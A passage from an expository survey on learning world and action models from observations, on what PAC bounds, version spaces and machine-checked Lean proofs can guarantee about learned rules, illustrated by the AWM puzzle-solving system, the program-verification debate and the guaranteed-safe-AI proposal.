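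The bound on the number of observations grows slowly with the number of candidate programs. The small ILP problem described earlier, with four background predicates, had 70,254 possible clauses and about 2.5 billion programs of one or two clauses. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, the bound is about 15,800 observations for single clauses and 26,200 for the programs, so it rises by about two-thirds when the space becomes about 35,000 times larger.

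A model with an error rate of 0.1% may still lack a rule that rarely applies. To exclude this, we must show that no mistake can be rare. Suppose we can sort all cases into kinds of situation, so that the true dynamics and each model in H treat all cases of one kind alike. Suppose also that each kind has probability at least p in the training data. A model with any mistake is then wrong on at least one whole kind, so its error rate is at least p. If we choose ε below p, a model with an error rate of at most ε must have no errors.

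For example, take 20 kinds of situation with two possible outcomes each. There are 2²⁰ ways to assign the outcomes, which is about a million models. If p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, then with ε just below 0.001 the bound is

```
m ≥ (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.001  ≈  18,500
```

After about 18,500 independent observations, there is a 99% chance that only the right model is left.

In this example, a more direct calculation shows that fewer observations are enough. The right model is the only one left exactly when every kind of situation has appeared at least once. The chance that some kind is missing is at most 20e^(−pm), which falls to 1% at about 7,600 observations. The general bound is higher because it accounts for the number of models but not for how they are related.

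Both calculations need a value for p, which the learner cannot measure. A kind of situation that never appeared in 18,500 observations may be impossible or may have a probability of one in a million. Somebody who knows the environment has to supply p as an assumption.

### Does the guarantee cover larger worlds?

A PAC guarantee normally applies only to the distribution the data came from. Proving that a model is exact on every kind of situation is stronger, because the model then remains exact in larger worlds, which may contain the same situations in different proportions.

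If every rule in H for moving right in a world with walls depends only on the next cell, there are two kinds of situation, wall ahead and no wall ahead. Both are common in 8 by 8 worlds, and a 32 by 32 world adds no others. A learner that has seen both therefore has the right rule for worlds of every size.

If the rules can also test which column the player is in, "column 6 with open floor ahead" becomes a separate kind, because the column-six rule treats it differently from open floor elsewhere. This kind has probability zero in 8 by 8 worlds, where column 7 is a wall. So no positive p exists for this larger space of rules, and no amount of 8 by 8 data can remove the column-six rule. The world and the observations are the same in both examples, so whether the data single out the right rule depends on which other rules the learner can express.

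In the example of the doors in two colours, the new situations come from the world itself. A learner can also face infinitely many kinds of situation. If a lamp lights up whenever some chain of wires connects it to a battery, each longer chain may count as a new kind, and small worlds contain only short chains. A guarantee for worlds of all sizes therefore needs the assumption that the outcome depends on a limited set of local facts, all of which occur in the training worlds. The observations can refute this assumption but can't prove it.

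### Identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold proposed a different goal in 1967, one that allows infinitely many hypotheses. The learner receives an endless stream of observations and chooses a model after each one. It identifies the true dynamics in the limit if, from some point on, it always chooses the same correct model.

One method that achieves this is to list all the models and always name the first one that fits the data so far. Suppose the first correct model is number 500. Each of the 499 before it is wrong about some case, so if every possible case eventually appears in the data, all 499 will be ruled out. The learner then reaches number 500 and stays there. The list can contain every program of any length in a given rule language, provided each program always produces an answer.

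The stream of observations must include larger and larger worlds. Otherwise, it might never contain a counterexample to a faulty rule that fails only at some larger size. The learner also cannot tell when it has reached its final model, because the next observation might refute the current one. Stella and Loguinov measured QORA's learning time as the number of observations before its last error. An experimenter can identify that error once the run is complete, but the program cannot identify it while learning.

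Gold also showed that some problems become impossible when the learner sees only successes. Suppose a gate opens either when a room has at most n lamps, for some unknown n, or for any number of lamps. A learner that always names the largest number seen so far as the limit will eventually be right if there is a limit, but will never settle if there is none. If it names "no limit" at some point, the true limit might be the largest number seen so far, and no later success could refute its answer. The problem becomes solvable when the record also includes failed attempts, because the learner can name "no limit" until the gate fails to open.

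### Systems with hidden states

So far the learner has seen the whole state. In automata learning, the system has a hidden memory, as a network protocol does, and the learner can only send inputs and read outputs. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, describe the usual setup, in which the learner can make two types of query. With an output query, it asks what the system returns for a given sequence of inputs. With an equivalence query, it asks whether its current model is equivalent to the system, and a teacher replies "yes" or gives a sequence on which the two differ.

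In L#, the algorithm that Kruger and colleagues build on, each such counterexample reveals a state missing from the model. A system with finitely many states can produce only finitely many of these counterexamples, so the learner eventually reaches a correct model. The teacher then confirms that the model is correct, which requires the teacher to have the correct answer already.

Without a teacher, engineers replace the equivalence query with a set of tests. No finite set is enough without further assumptions. If the longest test contains 99 inputs, a door that jams only at the hundredth will pass them all. But a system needs extra states to count to 100, so engineers design k-complete sets of tests, which detect every faulty model as long as the real system has at most k more states than the model. Passing such a set proves that the model is correct, provided that bound holds.

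Raising the bound by one hidden state can multiply the number of tests by roughly the number of inputs, and running the tests already accounts for most of the interaction with the system. In many protocols, once an input has caused an error, every later output is also an error. Kruger and colleagues prove that tests for such systems can stop at the first error without losing completeness. A user who also knows which inputs cause errors can shorten the tests further, but if that knowledge is wrong, the shorter tests no longer guarantee a correct model.

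### Inventing predicates from actions alone

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, give the learner no states and no outputs, only sequences of actions that were possible in a hidden domain. Their program, SIFT, has to invent the predicates as well as the rules. One such sequence, or trace, comes from a world in which an agent delivers packages:

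```
pick(o1, c),  move(c, c'),  drop(o1, c'),  pick(o1, c')
```

SIFT proposes a predicate by listing the actions that change it, then checks whether the trace is consistent with that list. The check relies on the single assumption that actions in the hidden domain never set a fact to the value it already has. Consecutive changes to the same fact must therefore alternate between making it true and making it false.

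Suppose a predicate p(x) changes exactly when the agent picks up or drops x. For the package o1, the relevant actions are pick, drop, pick. If "pick" makes p true and "drop" makes it false, the changes alternate as required. SIFT accepts p, which we can read as "the agent is holding x".

Now suppose that only "pick" changes a predicate q(x). The two "pick" actions then occur with nothing between them that changes q. The second would have to change q in the opposite direction from the first, but an action always has the same effect, so SIFT rejects q.

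In general, the program has to give each action a sign, plus or minus, so that consecutive changes have different signs. It picks a sign for one action, works out the signs this forces on other actions, and stops if it finds a contradiction. This takes very little time. The actions and the number of objects they name are fixed, so there are finitely many predicates to check. Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms, has 16,383 possible predicates with two arguments. Sorting the objects into types reduces that number to 12.

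SIFT keeps every predicate that passes. It then sets each action's preconditions to all the facts that held every time the action appeared in the traces.

Gösgens and colleagues prove that the predicates of the hidden domain pass this check on any set of traces. For a predicate that does not belong, there is always some set of traces that refutes it, if the traces may also record when two action sequences lead to the same state. Since there are finitely many candidates, a finite set of such traces refutes all the wrong ones. The learned domain is then equivalent to the hidden one, meaning that both allow the same sequences of actions. This applies to any number of objects, because the learned actions contain variables. (The user still has to supply the fixed facts of each new world, such as which cells are adjacent.)

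The theorem guarantees that a sufficient set of traces exists, but it does not provide a way to check whether a given set is sufficient. Gösgens and colleagues note that proving sufficiency is not simple and that the problem may be undecidable in general, in which case no program could solve it for every domain.

### When the traces are not informative enough

The researchers therefore checked the learned domains by experiment. In each of 14 domains, SIFT learned from one world, and they tested the result on sequences from another, usually larger one. For example, SIFT learned the sliding-tile puzzle on a 3-by-3 board, and they tested what it learned on a 4-by-4 board. With traces that recorded which states were the same, the learned domains passed every test in all 14 cases. With five traces without this information, they passed every test in 12. The exceptions were Grid, where an agent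 opens locked cells with keys, and Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes.

| Domain | Training data | Predicates that passed SIFT's check (average) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Plain traces | 29.7 | 0% |
| Grid | Traces with matching states marked | 7 | 100% |
| Grid with an added "lock" action | Plain traces | 7 | 100% |
| Sokoban | Plain traces | 126.2 | 4% |
| Sokoban | Traces with matching states marked | 3 | 100% |
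| Sokoban with an added "pull" action | Plain traces | 3 | 100% |

As the middle column shows, the failures occurred because too many wrong predicates were still consistent with the traces. Each plain trace in these two domains contained about 10,000 actions, but random play soon gets stuck, for example when a box ends up in a corner, and the trace then repeats the same few situations. The added actions let the agent undo such moves, and traces of 800 and 300 actions were then enough.

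Grid has a further problem. An agent opens each lock only once in a trace, from one cell, so no plain trace can show that opening it from a different cell would have led to the same state. SIFT therefore cannot learn Grid from any number of plain traces, whereas in Sokoban a longer or luckier sample could in principle contain the missing evidence.

The 100% figures also depend on how the researchers chose the data. They made the plain traces roughly as short as they could be while five random traces still gave perfect results. They could find this length only because they had the hidden domains to test against. Fewer traces gave worse results. In the delivery domain, the pass rate was 36% with one trace, 68% with two, 84% with three and 100% with four. Someone without access to the hidden domain would not know which of these pass rates a learned model had reached.

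SIFT's input also contains information about what each action affects, because a STRIPS action must name every object whose facts it changes. In the sliding-tile puzzle, a move must name the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters, so whoever records the traces already has to know what the move affects. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) removes this requirement for a learner whose input includes the states. The paper's program, SYNTH, can learn the puzzle from the bare labels "up", "down", "left" and "right". It searches for conditions that pick out exactly one object each time, such as the blank cell, the cell next to it or the tile in that cell.

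The same researchers later combined the two methods. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions*, present SIFT+, which sees no states and not all the objects involved in an action, and SYNTH+, which also sees some of the predicates. They prove that a sufficient set of traces exists for SIFT+ under three main conditions:

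- each action changes the state in the way that SIFT also assumes;
- the agent can always get back to where it started;
- the program can work out the missing objects one after another, without needing one to find another and vice versa.

With SYNTH+, the observable predicates may break such a circle. In the experiments, SIFT+ received on average 55% of the objects that the full actions would name. It passed all the tests in every domain, including Grid and Sokoban, and SYNTH+ did the same in the three domains where it was tried. The traces marked matching states, so the success on Grid is consistent with the proof that plain traces are insufficient for that domain.

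### What is certain while several models remain

A learner that cannot tell whether it has enough data can still safely rely on whatever all the models consistent with that data agree on. Aineto and Scala apply this idea to actions with preconditions and effects, using Tom Mitchell's version space method, developed around 1980. They assume that the learner sees complete states and that each precondition is a list of facts that must all hold.

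Suppose a learner twice observes the action "unlock" in a world with three facts: whether the player has a key, whether a lamp is lit and whether the door is open. A precondition may require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which gives 27 possible preconditions. There are likewise 27 possible effects, so there are 729 possible models.

1. The player has the key, the lamp is lit and the door is closed. "Unlock" works. The door is now open and nothing else has changed.
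2. The player has no key, the lamp is lit and the door is closed. "Unlock" fails.

The first observation limits the precondition to facts that were true at the time, which were "has key", "lamp lit" and "door closed". The effect must include "door open", and may also include "lamp lit" and "has key", since making a true fact true changes nothing. That leaves 8 preconditions and 4 effects. The second observation rules out every precondition that was satisfied when the action failed. The 4 remaining preconditions all require the key, and each can be combined with any of the 4 effects, so 16 models remain.

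The learner can describe all 16 by their extremes, without listing them. The strictest precondition is "has key, lamp lit, door closed" and the weakest is "has key". The smallest effect is "door open" and the largest is "door open, lamp lit, has key". Aineto and Scala build two models from these extremes.

The sound model uses the strictest precondition and the smallest effect. The complete model uses the weakest precondition and allows the result of any of the four effects, so it may predict several possible next states.

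| State before "unlock" | Sound model | Complete model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, lamp lit, door closed | The door opens | The door opens | It will work |
| Key, lamp off, door closed | Not possible | The door opens, and the lamp may light up | Undecided |
| No key | Not possible | Not possible | It will fail |

Aineto and Scala prove that neither the sound model nor the complete model can be improved without more data. The sound model permits exactly the transitions that every model consistent with the data permits, and the complete model permits exactly those that at least one such model permits.

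The undecided row also shows which experiment to try next. Suppose the player unlocks the door with the lamp off, and the lamp stays off. The learner can then rule the lamp out of both the precondition and the effect. If the player next tries "unlock" on a door that is already open and the action fails, the only remaining precondition is "has key, door closed". Two descriptions of the effect remain, "door open" and "door open, has key", but they make the same predictions because the player must already have the key. After four observations, the learner has the right rule and, unlike a learner in Gold's setting, can recognise that it does.

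That certainty depends on assuming that the true precondition is a list of conditions joined by "and". If either a key or a password would open the door, the learner might settle on the key rule before anyone tried the password. Opening the door later with only the password would then leave no consistent model. Aineto and Scala point out that an empty version space shows either that the data contain errors or that the hypothesis space does not include the true model. A version space with one model left does not show that the data are free of errors and the hypothesis space includes the true model.

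The worked example has one door, but the method also applies to lifted actions, which use variables for the door and the key. The conclusions then cover any number of doors, as long as the outcome depends only on facts about the objects named in the action. This restriction also greatly reduces the data needed. In four standard planning domains, Aineto and Scala found that successful plans gave no further distinct examples after the second of 20 problems. When they gave the actions extra parameters, which enlarged the hypothesis space, the number of distinct examples rose by a factor of 10 to 30.

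### Plans that cannot fail

*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers an agent that has only a record of successful plans and must never try an action that might not work. One example is a team of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body.

For each action, their method takes as preconditions every fact that was true each time the action was used, and it predicts only the changes that were recorded. In the door example, the first observation alone would produce the same rule as the sound model. Stern and Juba prove that this model is safe, meaning that whenever it permits an action, the action works and has exactly the predicted result. The true preconditions held every time the action succeeded, so the model requires them. If an effect of the action never showed up as a change, the fact it makes true was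 already true each time. The model therefore requires that fact too, so the effect will not change anything when the model permits the action.

However, the model may be too cautious. Stern and Juba describe a truck that delivers a package among three places. After one recorded trip, in their model, the truck can drive from A to B only if the package is where it was on that trip. A second trip with the package elsewhere removes the unnecessary condition.

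They also calculate how much data makes such caution rare. Suppose the recorded plans and the new problem come from the same distribution. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and d the largest number of values that a variable can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner will fail to find a plan for at most a fraction ε of new problems if the number of recorded plans is

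```
m ≥ (2 · ln d · |A| / ε) · ( |X| + log₂(2|A|/δ) )
```

The truck world has two variables (the locations of the truck and the package), at most four values for each, and 12 actions if we count only drives between different places. For ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives about 7,300 plans. Such a small world should need far fewer in practice, but the bound is high because it has to hold for any distribution, however unhelpful.

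The guarantee that the planner finds a plan is only probabilistic. Any plan it does find is certain to work, even if the new problem is unlike any in the record, as long as the data are free of errors and the actions have the assumed form. Stern and Juba do not promise that the learner will ever have the exact model, and they note that no finite number of recorded plans can guarantee this, since an action may never appear or may appear in too few different states. SIFT's theorem is compatible with this because it guarantees only that a sufficient set of traces exists, not that a given sample will contain it.

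What a planner can conclude from a learned model depends on which of these properties the model has.

| Planner's result | With a sound or safe model | With a complete model |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a plan | The plan works in the real environment | The plan may fail |
| It proves that there is no plan | A plan may still exist | No plan exists in the real environment |

The bottom row also applies to other statements about what can never happen. If no sequence of actions in a complete model leads to a collision, none does in the real environment. In a sound model, there may be no such sequence only because the model leaves out the actions that would cause a collision. Claims about the lowest possible cost are also of this type, since they mean that no plan has a lower cost. Pan and colleagues' puzzle-solving system proved two bounds that were wrong for the game because the rules it had learned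 were not complete in this sense.

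## What does a machine-checked proof about a learned model establish?

Pan and colleagues' Algebraic World Model (AWM) is a system that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. A language model guesses the rules and writes the proofs, and ordinary programs check its work.

AWM starts by exploring the game. It writes each guess as a short Python program called a concept, which contains a claim in words, a description of when the claim applies, and a checker. The checker labels every recorded transition as agreeing with the claim, contradicting it, or lying outside its scope. When a concept fails, the language model must revise or withdraw it before AWM can act again. In 25 games, AWM recorded 742 concepts and withdrew 143.

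The next stage simplifies the concepts. In the game lp85, buttons move coloured tiles, and AWM replaced the eleven concepts it had written for four kinds of button with one rule, that each button rearranges the tiles in its own fixed pattern. Merging rules can make them too lenient, so AWM also keeps up to 120 deliberately corrupted transitions per game, and the new rules must reject every one that the old rules rejected. In lp85, the merged rule rejected all 55 corrupted transitions that the eleven concepts had rejected, and 21 more.

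Finally, AWM translates 220 of its 283 rules into the proof assistant Lean 4 and leaves the others in Python, including two about how lp85 displays the remaining budget. Lean replays the recorded winning run of each of the 183 levels and compares the computed states with the recorded ones. On every level, the states matched in the parts of the game that the Lean models represent.

### What Lean checks

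Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each proof, so nobody needs to trust the person, search program or language model that found it.

Here is the column-six rule for a row without walls, with a one-step version of the theorem that is false in 9 by 9 worlds:

```
def right (col : Nat) : Nat :=
  if col = 6 then col else col + 1

theorem never_past_six (col : Nat) (h : col ≤ 6) : right col ≤ 6 := by
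  unfold right
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines define what "right" does. The theorem is that a player in column 6 or further left will not be past column 6 after the action. The last two lines prove this by splitting the definition into its two cases and using a standard procedure for the arithmetic.

The definition of "right" is a premise. Lean checks that it makes sense as mathematics, but not that it matches the game.

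AWM's proofs depend on many more definitions of this kind: the objects, the legal actions, what each action does and costs, what counts as winning, and the starting position, which AWM reads from the first screen. AWM must state any assumption it has not settled as an explicit condition of the theorem. Pan and colleagues also reject any proof with a missing step or a computation that bypasses the kernel, and they allow only three standard axioms of Lean's logic. These precautions prevent gaps in the reasoning but do not check whether the definitions are true.

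### A goal that no sequence of actions can reach

To prove that a level can be won, AWM only needs to give Lean one winning sequence, but proving that it can't be won means excluding every sequence, including those AWM never tried. One way to do this is to find an inductive invariant that is false in every winning state.

In the first level of lp85, 20 coloured tiles form a closed belt, and each click moves all of them one place around it. The player wins when a yellow tile reaches a marked slot. Pan and colleagues recoloured the only yellow tile. AWM then proved that nobody can win the altered level, using the invariant "there are no yellow tiles".

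- It is true at the start.
- A click rearranges the tiles without repainting them, so if there were no yellow tiles before, there are none afterwards.
- A winning state has a yellow tile in the slot, so the invariant is false there.

If a level lacks the colour needed to win, no number of clicks can win it. The proof is by induction and uses only the fact that every button rearranges tiles, so with the merged rule AWM needs to prove this only once for all the buttons. Pan and colleagues compared the merged rule with the eleven original concepts on a range of levels. For levels without the needed colour, the typical proof took 28 lines with the merged rule and about 75 with the eleven original concepts.

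### A minimum cost for winning

Some levels have a reachable goal but too small a budget. For these, AWM uses a potential function V, which gives each state w a number that is never more than the cost of winning from there. It has to meet two conditions, where w′ is the state that follows w after action a:

```
V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′)    for every legal action a
V(w) ≤ 0                     if w is a winning state
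```

Suppose a player starts in cell 0 of a corridor and has to reach the exit in cell 12. Each move uses 1 unit of fuel, and stepping on the fuel can in cell 5 gives back 3 units. Let V be the distance to the exit, minus 3 if the can is still there.

An ordinary move costs 1 and brings the player at most one cell closer, so V falls by at most 1. The move from cell 4 to cell 5 costs 1 − 3 = −2. V is 8 − 3 = 5 before this move and 7 after it. Since 5 ≤ −2 + 7, the first condition holds. At the exit, V is 0 or less.

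Now take any winning sequence with costs c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Applying the first condition to each step in turn gives

```
V(w₀) ≤ c₁ + V(w₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + V(w₂) ≤ … ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ + V(wₙ) ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ
```

Every win therefore costs at least V(w₀) = 12 − 3 = 9, so winning is impossible with a budget of 8. Walking straight to the exit costs exactly 9, so no better bound is possible. The proof covers sequences of every length, although Lean only has to check single steps, the winning states and the general argument that connects them.

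If a learned model lacked the rule about fuel, V could be the distance to the exit. It would satisfy both conditions in that model and prove a minimum cost of 12. The proof would be valid, but the real corridor has a win with a cost of 9.

### Two levels that nobody can win

Pan and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on a game called sc25, in which the player steers a block to an exit. The player can also cast spells by clicking patterns on a small panel, which resize the block, teleport it or fire a shot. Each move or click uses one unit, completing a spell uses one more, fuel restores ten, and the winning move uses none.

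The researchers rearranged two levels and used the game engine, the program that runs the game, to search every reachable configuration, about 0.9 million in one level and 1.4 million in the other. The smallest budgets that allowed a win were 19 in level 4 and 36 in level 5, so the researchers set the budgets to 18 and 35.

The experiment compared AWM, running on Claude Opus 5.5, with two language models that had only ordinary coding tools. Each system played each level in three separate runs of up to eight attempts each. After every attempt, it had to state whether the level could be won and give its reasons.

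| System | Runs with a valid Lean proof of impossibility | Runs that claimed impossibility at any point | Correct minimum cost at first | Correct minimum cost after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Comparing the proof counts is unfair because only the AWM runs received a Lean template and instructions to write a proof, while the other runs could use any form of argument. The minimum costs are a better comparison, though six runs on two levels of one game are a small sample.

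AWM's two wrong bounds came from rules that were too strict. One run proved a minimum of 20 for level 4 because its rules did not allow a small block to collect fuel by growing over it. Another proved a minimum of 47 for level 5 because a failed shot had been attributed to the shot's range, when terrain had blocked it.

Both runs still correctly concluded that the levels were impossible. Valid reasoning from a false premise can lead to a true conclusion, so these verdicts were not evidence that the rules were correct. If the researchers had set the budget in level 4 to 19, the proof of a minimum of 20 would have implied that the level was impossible, even though it would have been winnable.

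The researchers then told AWM in these two runs that a lower-cost win existed, without revealing its cost or the faulty rule. Within four more attempts, AWM had corrected both rules and proved new bounds of 19 and 37. The bound of 37 includes one unit for the winning move, which actually has no cost. The researchers accept this because nobody can observe the cost of winning a level that can't be won. After the same message, GPT-6 Astra corrected its two wrong bounds without a proof, and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected neither of its own.

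The message came from people who already knew the true minimum. A learner in an unfamiliar world would not receive it, and would have little reason to keep looking once it had a valid proof that no better win exists.

### When a proof about the model holds for the game

An impossibility proof about the learned model also holds for the game if the model is complete, meaning that it permits everything the game permits. Pan and colleagues identify a weaker condition that is also enough. A model is a "sufficient cover" of a task if it reproduces, step by step, every optimal winning sequence in the game, which for these levels means every lowest-cost win. It may omit any number of other moves.

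Suppose, for contradiction, that the level is impossible in the model but winnable in the game. Then at least one winning sequence in the game has the lowest cost. The model reproduces that sequence and ends in a winning state, so the level is possible in the model. The models behind the bounds of 20 and 47 did not meet the condition.

This condition is hard to check without already knowing whether the level can be won, because anyone who can list the most efficient wins knows that. If there are no wins, every model meets the condition trivially. The learner's record isn't enough to check the condition either, because it would not contain a more efficient win that the learner never found.

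The researchers therefore checked the proofs against the game engine. Starting from the fixed opening, they generated every real transition possible within the budget and tested it against each proof's conditions. For a potential function, this meant checking the inequality with the real next state and the real cost. With the corrected versions of the two faulty models, five of the six proofs passed.

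The failed proof had given the correct minimum, 19, from the start, but its argument does not hold in the game. Its model let the block collect fuel in a situation where the game does not, and it left out a refund. As a result, some real transitions broke the invariant that the proof depended on.

The three proofs for level 5 passed only after the researchers extended them. The learned models left out some real moves, such as a blocked move that turns the block without shifting it, so the proofs did not cover the states that follow those moves. After the experiment, the researchers filled the gaps, kept the original bounds and rechecked every inequality, using programs outside Lean. Their exhaustive search of the same engine had already shown that neither level could be won, so the check tested the proofs and was not a way to learn anything new about the levels.

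### Separating errors in reasoning from errors in the rules

The main practical argument for such proofs is that they narrow down where a mistake can be. Claude Opus 5.5 without AWM gave one correct bound, but wrote that it had assumed, and not checked, "that my hand-counted path lengths are truly minimal". If that bound had been wrong, the mistake could have been in Claude's rules or in its counting. AWM's bound of 20 was wrong, but the deduction was already certain, so the mistake had to be in the premises.

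Pan and colleagues planted errors in three models to find out which mistakes their procedure catches. They compared a simple Python checker with Lean plus a separate audit of what each theorem states.

| Planted error | Caught by the Python checker | Caught by Lean and the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid data in the proof | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| The Lean model differs from the Python model | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
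| The bound is the wrong way round | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The theorem holds only because its premises are impossible or it covers no starting states | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A rule in the model is wrong | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| The theorem is about the wrong goal or an old version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The theorem "If the player is in two places at once, nobody can win" is true of any level because its premise is impossible. The kernel accepts it, but it has no bearing on real play. The audit flagged theorems like this. Neither method caught any of the 18 wrong rules, because a proof can validly use a wrong rule as a premise.

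A proof can still help someone search for an incorrect rule in the model. An error in a rule the proof never uses can't affect its conclusion, so the rules it does use are the ones worth testing. Pan and colleagues planted one wrong rule at a time in an accurate model of each level of a game. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the faulty model, a valid proof based on it and access to the game. To succeed, Claude had to produce a transition in the game that the faulty model predicted wrongly.

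| What Claude received | Successful runs, level 4 | Successful runs, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the evidence for each | 16 of 42 | 1 of 21 |
| The same, with a list of the rules used in the proof | 29 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The name of the faulty rule | 30 of 42 | 5 of 21 |

In level 4, the list helped almost as much as naming the faulty rule. Random play succeeded in 12 of 42 runs. The design favoured the list somewhat, because the researchers planted only errors that changed the minimum cost of winning. In level 5, the learner rarely set up a situation that exposed the error, even with the suspect rule identified and 5,000 actions per run.

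### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists argued about how proofs relate to the world long before anyone proved theorems about learned rules. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon. Smith (1985) used this false alarm in *The Limits of Correctness* to explain what a proof about a program can and can't do. The system's designers had not thought of the moon, so even a proof that the program met its specification would probably not have revealed the problem.

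Smith argued that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. Both use the same model of the world, and there was no theory of how such models relate to the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". The specification may also fail to express what its author wanted. If it calls for two numbers whose product is C, a program that always returns 1 and C satisfies it. Smith still thought the proofs useful, because trying to write one forces people to state their model explicitly and often reveals mistakes.

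The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable guarantee of a running program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". Deduction can establish an algorithm's properties because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical process.

In a reply titled *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that their field promised absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that some of the field's leading figures had promised them, and that he objected only to pursuing verification in the false belief that it could guarantee performance. The two sides nearly agreed on that narrower point. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight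 that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise treated verification as ordinary applied mathematics. A theorem about a model corresponds to a fact about the world if the model fits the world closely enough. We can rarely prove that it fits, but we can have good evidence that it does. Barwise called the mistake of treating a model as the thing it represents the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought that models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and understand how they work. Models of a computer's users and surroundings are much harder to get right.

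McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, made a similar distinction with the example of a program that directs aircraft to land. Whether the program gives the right instructions for the messages it receives is a mathematical question. Whether the aircraft land safely also depends on sensors, pilots and engines, so it becomes a mathematical question only within a theory of how those behave, and that theory needs its own evidence.

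Later experience supports this moderate view. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) describes how the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, still test it after fully verifying its functions. They test the parts that the proof takes as assumptions, the system's speed, and whether its functions do what people intended. Paulson adds that, on the available evidence, people don't find bugs in the verified code itself.

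A learned model has weaker evidence behind it than seL4 did. The developers of seL4 had the program's text and a detailed description of the machine, whereas AWM has only a record of its own play as evidence for its rules. Pan and colleagues could overcome this limitation for five proofs because the environment was itself a program they could run exhaustively.

### What guaranteed safe AI asks of a world model

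*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying such proofs to AI systems that act in the real world. Developers of powerful AI systems would provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Instead of a full proof, the verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

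The world model has to meet demanding conditions:

- It must predict the effects of the AI's outputs in enough detail to express the safety specification.
- It must cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than really exist.
- It must represent uncertainty, including the kind to which nobody can attach a probability.
- People must be able to audit the relevant parts of it, or monitor them while the system is running.

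It is safer for a model to allow too much than too little, for the same reason that complete action models support claims about what can never happen. AWM's two faulty models allowed too little. AWM's rules can be inspected, but they are deterministic and include no estimate of how likely they are to be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. Level 2 is a learned model of cause and effect that developers test against models made by people. At Level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A world model that a language model writes as a program might reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on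 how thoroughly people check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated for a model of this kind. They reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For human behaviour, they propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. Finally, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit.

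The last point is strong, and AWM's repairs illustrate it. The formula is less reassuring, because somebody has to supply ε for the situations that the AI will bring about. An error rate from ordinary data can greatly understate the error in those situations, as it did for Aguilar Martín's cart. Having an AI that plans well also would not give people a model they could read and check.

Critics have focused on whether the model matches reality. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather list specific threats and ask whether each is a real danger. As an example, he cited a proposal to require proof that whatever a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans, which he thought would take about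 a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the state of the world. Dickson's conclusion concerns strong guarantees against major threats in the near term, so it does not rule out narrower uses.

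The best-known attempt to build the necessary tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple first led at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. Its Technical Area 2 was meant to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped the selection because it would probably have chosen none of the applicants and because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the required abilities soon.

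According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme still aims in 2026 to produce a set of mathematical tools for assuring AI, but it is moving towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann, the new director, has written a new version of the programme's thesis. She recalls that the original, from early 2024, set out to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in business and in safety-critical work. Software and microchips are designed objects, and people can often write down what they are supposed to do, which makes them much closer to Barwise's favourable case than a model of human biology or of an economy would be.

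## What can still be proved when observations are noisy, random or continuous?

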